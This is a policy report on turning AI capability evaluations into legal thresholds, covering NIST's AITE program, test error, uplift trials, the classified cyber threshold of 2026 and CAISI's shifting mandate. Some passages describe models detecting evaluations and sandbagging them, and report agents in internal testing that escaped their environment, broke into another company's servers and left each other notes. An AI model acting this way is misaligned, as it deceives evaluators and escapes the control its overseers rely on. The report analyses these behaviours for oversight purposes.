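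NIST began to offer a remedy on a larger scale on 27 July 2026, when it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from CAISI. In the program's overview, NIST (2026) describes an isolated environment with common data, metrics and scoring. Developers can submit models. Researchers and other experts can contribute datasets, and in return NIST will test leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

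AITE is so far of little use for setting a threshold for dangerous capability. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first three tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But NIST plans to add tasks, and the arrangement for contributed data could help a state government. If NIST accepted the dataset, a state university with a private set of biosecurity questions might get comparable scores for several leading models without negotiating with each developer.

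Unreleased test data can still end up in a model's training data. If a company runs its model on its own servers, every test sends the questions to that company. NIST requires participants to accept an agreement and rules, and intends that no one train a model on the test data, but outsiders can't easily verify compliance. An evaluator can look for signs of leakage by adding new questions each year and comparing a model's scores on the old and new ones, as long as the two sets are equally hard.

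Cheating and leaked questions both raise a model's score, which makes a regulator more likely to cover a model that belongs below the threshold. The effect reverses if lawmakers used inflated scores to set the threshold. Suppose they chose 60% because an older model known to be harmless had scored just under that, but would have scored only 50% without cheating or leaked questions. A newer model that legitimately scored 58% would then fall below the threshold, even though it was clearly more capable than the old one. The tests used to set a threshold therefore need to be checked as carefully as those used to apply it.

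### Scores that come out too low

Weak elicitation lowers scores, as the message limits and faulty tool use probably did in the tests of o1. Good practice alone won't eliminate the problem. According to the Princeton comment, AI 800-2's principles for designing a test include comparability, cost control and optimizing the model's performance, and these can conflict. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it gave every model the same simple agent program. This is a good way to rank models, but the program may not suit any of them perfectly. To decide whether a model is dangerous, the tester should give up some comparability and build the best setup available for that model.

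Mistakes in a benchmark can also lower scores. If the answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a perfect model will get 95%, and a strong model may lose more points than a weak one that would have failed those questions anyway.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. A model might refuse more requests in a safeguard test than it would from a real user, or deliberately do badly in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

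Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of tasks and the legal threshold is 60%. If it recognizes a quarter of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them, it will score 52.5%. Adding more tasks would narrow the error bar without correcting the score.

It is easier to show that a model recognized a test than that it deliberately underperformed, since a model may remark that a task looks artificial and still do its best. Rao and colleagues present the change in behavior as a suspicion, and list identifying deceptive behavior among the challenges for monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users, has urged NIST to support technical methods for dealing with test awareness, according to its *All Governance Papers*. Until such methods exist, a regulator has no good basis for adjusting scores by a fixed number of points to account for deliberate underperformance.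 It can ask testers to compare results on obviously artificial tasks with results on realistic ones, and to look for models that fail easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same type. Testers who are allowed to train the model further can also check whether a little more training raises its scores suspiciously far.

Errors that put a model over the threshold will probably get more attention than errors that keep it under. A developer whose model crosses the threshold because of cheating or leaked questions has a strong reason to find the mistake, and may have the transcripts to prove it. But the developer benefits when weak elicitation or sandbagging keeps a model under the threshold, and the people the model endangers don't know about the error. A law could correct for some of this by clearing a model only if the whole error interval lies below the threshold. In the GPQA example, with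 a threshold of 72% and a margin of 4.4 points, a model would need to score below 67.6%. That rule accounts only for chance, so the law would also have to require evidence that the testers seriously tried to elicit the model's full capabilities.

Testing again after release is another safeguard. AI 800-4 draws on 87 papers and on three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. In it, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how people interact with it, how secure it is, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society. Security monitoring is the most relevant to a misuse threshold because it can reveal attacks that the original testers never tried.

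AI 800-4 is a final report but not a standard. It records that best practices and validated methods are still immature, and that companies share too little information about incidents. A legislature could not simply require developers to "monitor in accordance with AI 800-4", but it could require them to report specified incidents and treat an incident report as grounds for reopening an earlier decision that a model was below the threshold.

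### From scores to uplift

Even an accurate score describes only the model. The harm that worries lawmakers depends on what people do with it, and a rough formula shows how:

extra harm ≈ people who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success.

Uplift is the difference between people's success rate with the model and their success rate without it. A benchmark score doesn't account for the success rate without the model, so a model with a high score may provide little uplift. A model that scored only 60% on a set of chemistry questions could still provide a lot of uplift if it explained the one step at which most novices give up.

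NIST is still taking comments on SP 2400-801, its draft on measuring uplift, so the recommendations may change. NIST also uses "uplift" more broadly than most laws would. When it announced its agreement with OpenMined, it gave "workforce or productivity uplift" as an example of what it hoped to measure. A statute that refers to uplift should therefore specify the task and the kind of user.

The most informative design is a randomized trial. Researchers recruit people with similar skills, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and have graders score the results without knowing who was in which group. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated. Another design needs fewer people because each person does some tasks with the model and others without it. However, what participants learn from the model can help them on later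 tasks without it, which makes the measured uplift too small.

Researchers also have to choose what the control group may use. If the control group uses a search engine, the trial shows what the model adds to information already online. A comparison with last year's AI models shows only what the new release adds, so it can miss danger that builds up gradually over several releases. A trial with three groups could measure both.

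Chance errors are large because people are expensive to test, which keeps trials small. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 12 of 40 people succeeded with a model and 4 of 40 without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or 8.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. This is decent evidence that the model helps, but a very poor estimate of how much. Reducing the margin of error to plus or minus 5 points would take about 460 people in each group.

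Other errors have a direction:

- **Control participants use AI anyway.** If a quarter of the control group secretly used the model with the same success as the other group, the control group's success rate would rise from 10% to 15%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15.
- **Participants use the model badly.** Novices may ask vague questions or give up after one refusal. A real attacker could have months to learn, so the trial would understate the danger.
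- **The groups know which one they are in.** People without the model may lose heart and stop trying, which exaggerates the uplift.
- **The task is a substitute.** Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they use a harmless procedure with similar steps. The result may be too high or too low, depending on how well the substitute matches the real obstacles.

Uplift is a better measure for some risks than for others. In the simulated network attack on which the institutes tested Kimi K3, the agent did nearly all the work after someone gave it a goal and initial access. As agents need less human help, their own success rate becomes a closer measure of the harm they could do. In chemistry and biology, a person still has to obtain materials and carry out the work, so uplift trials give a legislature more of the information it needs.

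A trial can take months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Agencies could run trials occasionally and use the results to interpret benchmarks that they can run in days. If novices gained nothing from models that scored 40% and 55% on a held-out chemistry test but clearly gained from one that scored 70%, an agency would have a reason to set the threshold between 55% and 70%. It would need to repeat the trial from time to time because, as people get better at using models, a model that scores 60% may help them more than it once would have.

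## The classified cyber threshold of 2026

The federal government already has one threshold based on capability tests. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability is a "covered frontier model". The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House has also kept the accompanying rules for developers private, and there is no public list of the models that have reached the threshold.

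### From Mythos to a 30-day window

The administration had resisted regulating AI until models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the change. In early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to a New York Times report summarized in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is close to what the president eventually signed.

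A May draft of the order would have given the government 90 days of access to each model. Trump abandoned that draft, and the June order cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes a White House post as saying, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

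The shorter period limits the evidence the government can collect. CAISI took 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to finish testing it, so a month is probably enough for a full set of automated hacking tests. It is too short for most uplift trials.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August. Under the text published by the White House, the process works like this:

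1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War.
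4. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
6. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The third step is ambiguous. The order mentions setting the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. The law firm Wiley concluded in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* that the three departments set the threshold and the director designates the models. The NSA helps set the threshold on any of these readings, because the Department of War acts through it.

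The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. The government could therefore have a model for well over a month before its general release, although the order guarantees no minimum.

In section 3(c) of the order, the president ruled out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The government had never before used that export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after letting a limited group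 of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again.

OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organizations for two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, put the number of approved organizations at roughly 100 in August and noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

A developer thinking of refusing a voluntary review therefore knows that the government recently used a compulsory power against a competitor. This probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it also gives them more reason to want a low score. A developer that disagrees with a designation has little recourse under the order, because section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

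### Where NIST and the center fit in

The three departments have to consult the Secretary of Commerce "through the Director of" NIST when they design the process. NIST appears nowhere else in the order, and the center does not appear at all. Commerce and NIST are not on the list of officials the NSA's director has to consult before making a determination. The order gives NIST only an advisory role, although Tom's Hardware described it as one of the builders of the benchmark.

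The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that the order seemed to have the Treasury lead this work. The Treasury knows the security threats to banks but, the institute argued, lacks the expertise to run a government-wide response to AI risks.

In practice the center kept testing frontier models. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, and its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with the company afterward. But the tests appear to have had little influence on senior officials' decisions. Transformer also relayed a report that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary process.

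In August, the White House was still finalizing the roles of NIST and CISA, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). No later public account seems to explain what the center does in the classified tests. It could contribute through TRAINS, a taskforce that it chairs and that includes the NSA. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the center work with the NSA and, where possible, publish its research. Officials had reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

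The classified process may use the center's hacking tests, harder versions of them or entirely different ones, so lawmakers should not assume that the center's published scores show which models the NSA would designate.

### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the departments had finished the voluntary framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. The official replied that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

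The next day, White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. People briefed on the meetings told reporters that a covered frontier model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that neither "state-of-the-art" nor a national security risk was clearly defined. Officials from several offices would review each model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

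Secure storage would let the testers run classified questions safely. The rest of the reported definition is harder to defend.

"State-of-the-art" is a relative term. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench in the center's tests. If the best models were scoring 90% a year later, a new model that scored 57% would no longer be state-of-the-art, but it could still do what alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. The classified threshold may be a fixed level of ability, but if the framework also requires a model to be near the frontier, dangerous models could drop out of coverage as the frontier advances.

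There is a practical argument for excluding open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary arrangement with Washington was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The center can also test those models after release.

That defense does not work for American companies that publish their weights. They cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model, and that some feared losing customers to closed models that looked "government-approved".

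Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the scores more relevant to the finished product, but developers use their models internally before release, and a review that late may not prevent harm from that use. In July 2026, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review shortly before release would probably have missed the start of the episode.

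### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued all four on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

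The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis for the program. It said in its complaint that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Even if the group won on every point, the public would still not learn the number or description that separates a covered model from an uncovered one.

In September the science office released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed little beyond the involvement of two officials. That month more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. The signatories on the copy posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street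 Institute.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the plaintiff in September. It did supply an index describing the records, whose contents appear in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

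| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

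The index is thin evidence, but it is some of the best available. The government has evidently treated at least one model as covered, because it cleared partners to use one. The messages to companies began on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were choosing partners before they had final rules. The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. If selection starts with a developer's customers, a university laboratory or small software project that buys nothing from the developer may never be considered.

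The national security claim also seems to conflict with the White House's position in August, when the official spoke of the framework as unclassified. That exemption protects only properly classified information. The government may have classified the document later, or parts of it may refer to the classified tests. If only those parts are classified, a court could order the release of the rest, although the government maintains that no part can be released separately. No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December.

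### One agency with two jobs

In October the Federation of American Scientists criticized the order for letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The Federation argued that no outside party with the relevant expertise could catch mistakes. If Wiley's reading is right, the director shares the job of setting the threshold with two other departments. The criticism still has force, because the NSA helps set the threshold and also applies it, and the officials the director must consult are all inside the executive branch.

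Mistakes are likely enough to matter. A classified report could contain an error like the conflicting scores in the published tests of o1, and far fewer people would be able to notice it.

The federation proposed using federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers work for the government under long-term contracts and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

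This would be an improvement and would take only a modest amount of extra time. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, try other ways of eliciting the model's abilities and report any disagreement to the NSA. But the proposal would make assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate the assessors and is already an important client of theirs. An assessor that reported to congressional committees as well as to the department could more easily challenge the NSA.

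The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. NIST could do this without revealing any test questions, and it would gain a public role in a process where it now has almost none.

### The case for a secret threshold

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them, as with any held-out benchmark. Another reason to keep hacking tests secret is that a realistic task may contain an unpatched flaw or a working method of attack that criminals could use if it were published. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposed much of the order but acknowledged that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

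These are good reasons to keep the tasks and detailed results secret, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that it was "60% on the classified test". A developer might gain more, by tuning a model to score 59%, but the government already shares its assessments with developers, so keeping the threshold from the public does little to prevent this.

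A description of the threshold in words would be more useful to lawmakers. The NSA could state, for example, that it designates models able to break into a defended company network without human help. Attackers would learn little from this, since public benchmarks already show which models are good at hacking.

De Mooy pointed to a precedent in export controls. For decades, the government published limits on such things as encryption key length and computer hardware performance but kept its assessment methods classified. A published capability threshold would give AI developers less certainty than those rules gave chipmakers, however, because a manufacturer knows how fast its chip is meant to run, while a developer has to test its model to find out how well it can hack. De Mooy's suggestion of a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests, would partly solve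 this problem, because a developer could at least predict whether its model would be reviewed.

The review procedure needs even less secrecy. De Mooy proposed annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The government could publish these without exposing any technical finding. She also argued that developers should get written reasons and a chance to appeal, and that they should be free to release a model when the review period runs out.

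### What outsiders could learn from the designations

The NSA may well have the best hacking tests in the country. It can set tasks that resemble real operations, so its scores could indicate danger much better than public benchmark scores do. It can also revise the threshold without waiting for Congress. But outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are realistic, whether the testers elicited the model's full ability or how much error the scores contain.

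They also couldn't interpret a change in the number of covered models. Suppose the NSA designated six of ten models in one year and three of ten in the next. Developers might have built safer models or withheld their best ones, or the NSA might have raised the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Any of these would also reduce designations.

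Publishing the designations after each model's release would make it much easier for a legislature to judge whether the secret threshold is a sensible place to start imposing duties. For example, if the NSA had designated every model that scored above 45% on ExploitBench and none that scored below 35%, the legislature could estimate where the threshold lay on that public benchmark. The NSA might object that adversaries could make the same estimate, but the estimate would not reveal the classified tasks.

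The NSA could also prove that it had not secretly changed the threshold. It would put the tests and the threshold in a file, add a long random string so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A cleared inspector could later check the file against the published hash. This would show that the standard had stayed the same, which the public cannot verify now, but not that the standard was a good one.

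Until the government releases something of this kind, the order is useful to lawmakers mainly as an example of how to design a threshold. It shows that agencies can set up a capability threshold within 60 days and that leading developers will discuss terms for early access, but it contains no number that a state legislature could copy. A state law that adopted the NSA's designations would impose duties based on a list the state might not be able to see, and a developer could hardly contest the test behind it.

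### A threshold for hacking alone

The order bases the designation on "advanced cyber capabilities". No public document extends the threshold to biology, chemistry or loss of human control, though the framework reportedly refers to national security risks, which sounds broader. A model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous chemical would fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking.

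The choice of agencies in section 3 reflects this focus. The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, which supply nuclear and biological expertise to the center's taskforce, have no named role.

Hacking scores are also a poor substitute for tests in other fields, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results across subjects suggest. A legislature worried about biological or chemical weapons would need a separate threshold for them, with its own tests.

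## How changes of mandate altered the evidence

No statute defines the center's tasks. Presidents and commerce secretaries have set them and can change them without asking Congress. The center's reports on individual models mostly covered American systems in 2024 and have covered Chinese ones since September 2025. The center's written mandate explains part of that shift, but the government also gave important instructions that it never published.

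### The missions of 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department created US AISI in November 2023 to support work that President Biden's executive order had assigned to the department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute's May 2024 strategic vision aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support institutions and coordination in the field. The department said the vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The department also wanted societies that uphold human rights to write the rules for AI.

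When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he gave it six tasks, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The table groups them by subject:

| Subject | Founding mission, 2023–24 | Mission since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Develop and spread practices for AI safety | Write guidelines on security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
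| Developers' models | Test them under voluntary agreements | Same, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Foreign models | Not a separate goal | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Work together through the TRAINS taskforce | Coordinate with defense, energy, homeland security, science and intelligence officials |
| Other countries | Cooperate on AI safety | Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of technical standards |

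The 2025 statement refers to security throughout, and "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. None of the six tasks requires the center to publish its test results, so a later order to stop publishing them would not have conflicted with the mandate.

The mission on NIST's website in late 2026 is almost identical, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. The wording therefore hardly changed during the upheavals of 2026.

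Some observers saw the 2025 renaming as continuity. Days beforehand, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement under which the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay within the agency. The testing agreements, the taskforce and the partnership with the British institute also remained in place.

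Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had said that standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that the center would keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

### Demonstrable risks and foreign models

Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks but did not define the term. A focus on demonstrable risks suits capability thresholds, which also depend on tests. But a danger may exist before anyone can demonstrate it. Loss of control was only a prediction until OpenAI's models escaped from testing in July 2026. If a testing agency had waited for such an incident, it would have had no measurements to give a legislature that wanted to act earlier.

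The examples don't exclude other risks, and the center has since helped write guidance on AI agents that breach their operators' controls. But its published reports on models concentrate on hacking, programming, science and misuse.

The new tasks on foreign models changed what the center published. The 2025 report on DeepSeek compared the capabilities of Chinese and American models, counted downloads, and measured the models' agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. These topics match the instructions to study competition, adoption and foreign influence. In 2024 the center published two full reports on unreleased American models. Since September 2025 it has published at least five on Chinese models, including the joint report on Kimi K3.

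The mandate is only part of the explanation, because the 2025 text covers the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems and so would allow a report devoted to an American model. Another part is that the center needs cooperation only from American developers.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July of that year, names CAISI in about 15 recommendations. Several repeat the June mandate, but others gave it new work:

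- **Advice to agencies.** The center was to help publish guidelines for federal agencies that run their own evaluations, and to hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- **Security and incidents.** It was to help developers protect their models from theft and insiders, share information about threats to AI systems, and prepare teams that respond to AI failures.
- **Research.** It was to join a Defense Department program on understanding and controlling AI systems, and help organize a hackathon to test them.
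- **Intelligence.** It was to help collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects, and advise on an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

The plan also widened the range of dangers to be tested, adding radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives to Lutnick's examples of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also mentioned "novel" risks that might emerge in the near future, which is somewhat at odds with a focus on demonstrable risks.

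The most useful passage for anyone writing a legal threshold may be the White House's general statement that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. The guidelines for agencies were also meant to help them check compliance with existing law. So although the administration opposed "onerous" regulation and did not endorse a new threshold, it accepted that test results could have legal uses.

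The plan also gives a good reason for testing American models. The White House reasoned that because American companies lead, the risks in their models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By that reasoning, test results for American models would give a legislature the earliest possible warning, but the center publishes those results least.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on national security evaluations but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

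### The duty to oppose burdensome foreign rules

CAISI must represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This could weaken its evaluations as evidence for legal thresholds. If CAISI found that an American model helped novices plan a chemical attack, a European regulator could cite the finding in support of a strict rule, and CAISI might then have to argue against a rule based on its own evidence. Staff who foresaw this would have a reason to delay the report, word it mildly or not publish it.

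Defenders of the center can reply that the duty concerns only unnecessary foreign rules. Accurate measurements help show which rules are necessary, and a center known for slanting its results would be a poor advocate. The center also has no regulatory power to protect or expand. Lutnick said in May 2025 that people want a place to find out whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

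The center's record gives this reply some support. In July 2026 it and the British institute published figures showing that leading American models were better than Kimi K3 at attacking a simulated company network. A foreign regulator could easily use those figures against American companies. But high scores for American models also serve the national interest in competition with China, even though results that make the models look harmless would serve it better in a dispute over regulation. Since the duty took effect, the center has published comparisons with China but no full report on the dangers of an American model, so its record does not really show whether the worry is justified.

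The duty probably has little effect on scores that outsiders can check, such as results on a public benchmark with a published budget. It could have more effect on which models the center reports on and whether it calls a result alarming. A legislature can reasonably consult the center on how well a model performs a task, but it should get separate advice on whether a threshold is needed.

State legislators have a further reason for caution, because the center's parent department serves an administration with a view on state thresholds as well as foreign ones. The White House's Action Plan says that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations, though it also says that the government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

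### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and replaced him within days. Accounts of what happened differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

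A former employee of a developer could have a conflict of interest when testing its models. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier that year. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said many people believed hostility toward the company had driven the dismissal.

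Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The department gave no public reason and said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. In November, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running the center in addition to the rest of the agency.

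No public evidence suggests that the turnover changed any score. The center finished testing GLM-5.2 twelve days before the department confirmed Fall's departure, and the Kimi K3 report came out three days after the confirmation. The effect on publication is harder to judge, but a part-time acting director is probably less likely than a permanent one to win an argument with the White House over a report.

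### A small budget

The center's budget is $10 million a year. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan explains why Transformer described the British institute's funding as almost six times as large, while ABC News described it as eight times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

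Officials and legislators from the president's party have supported more money for the center. At a House hearing in January 2026, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year. As of July, a House bill to write the center's role into law capped funding at $20 million.

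The funding shortage limits human trials more than automated tests. Running 100 of the simulated attacks that UK AISI priced at about $85 each would cost $8,500. If an uplift trial needed two groups of 460 people and each participant cost $1,000, it would cost $920,000, or about 9% of the center's annual appropriation. A small budget therefore pushes the center toward automated benchmarks, which suit thresholds for hacking better than thresholds for chemistry and biology.

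Money cannot guarantee the center influence either. Transformer wrote that the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, but that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to it.

### What stopped in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on covered frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article.

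The government does not appear to have published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it to the Journal, saying only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the halt as covering reports on "leading AI models".

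The center's later publications show that the halt was not complete:

| Type of publication | Latest known example before the halt | Known examples after it |
|---|---|---|
| Full report on an American model | o1, December 2024 | None |
| American scores in a report on a Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Capability report on a Chinese model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, July 2026; NIST later listed GLM-5.3 |
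| Findings on Chinese censorship | Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | None |
| Guidance on methods and practices | Monitoring of released systems, March 2026 | Incident practices, October 2026; draft on uplift, November 2026 |

The simplest explanation is that the instruction applied to reports on American models, which developers usually share with the center in confidence. Officials could also have ordered a general halt and then approved the reports on Chinese models one at a time. Nothing public rules out either possibility. The pause is less likely to have expired, because no full report on an American model has followed.

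ABC News wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad given these later publications.

The instruction also ended less than the headlines suggested. The center's last full report on an American model appears to have been the one on o1, almost 18 months earlier, so legislators lost the prospect of new reports rather than a regular supply. The center still publishes scores for some American models, but it chooses those models to help readers judge a Chinese one. Its reports may therefore omit the newest American model or the tests most relevant to that model's dangers.

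### What Congress asked

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks. In a June letter, his office argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Only the first argument also covers American models, since the second concerns the DeepSeek reports, which continued.

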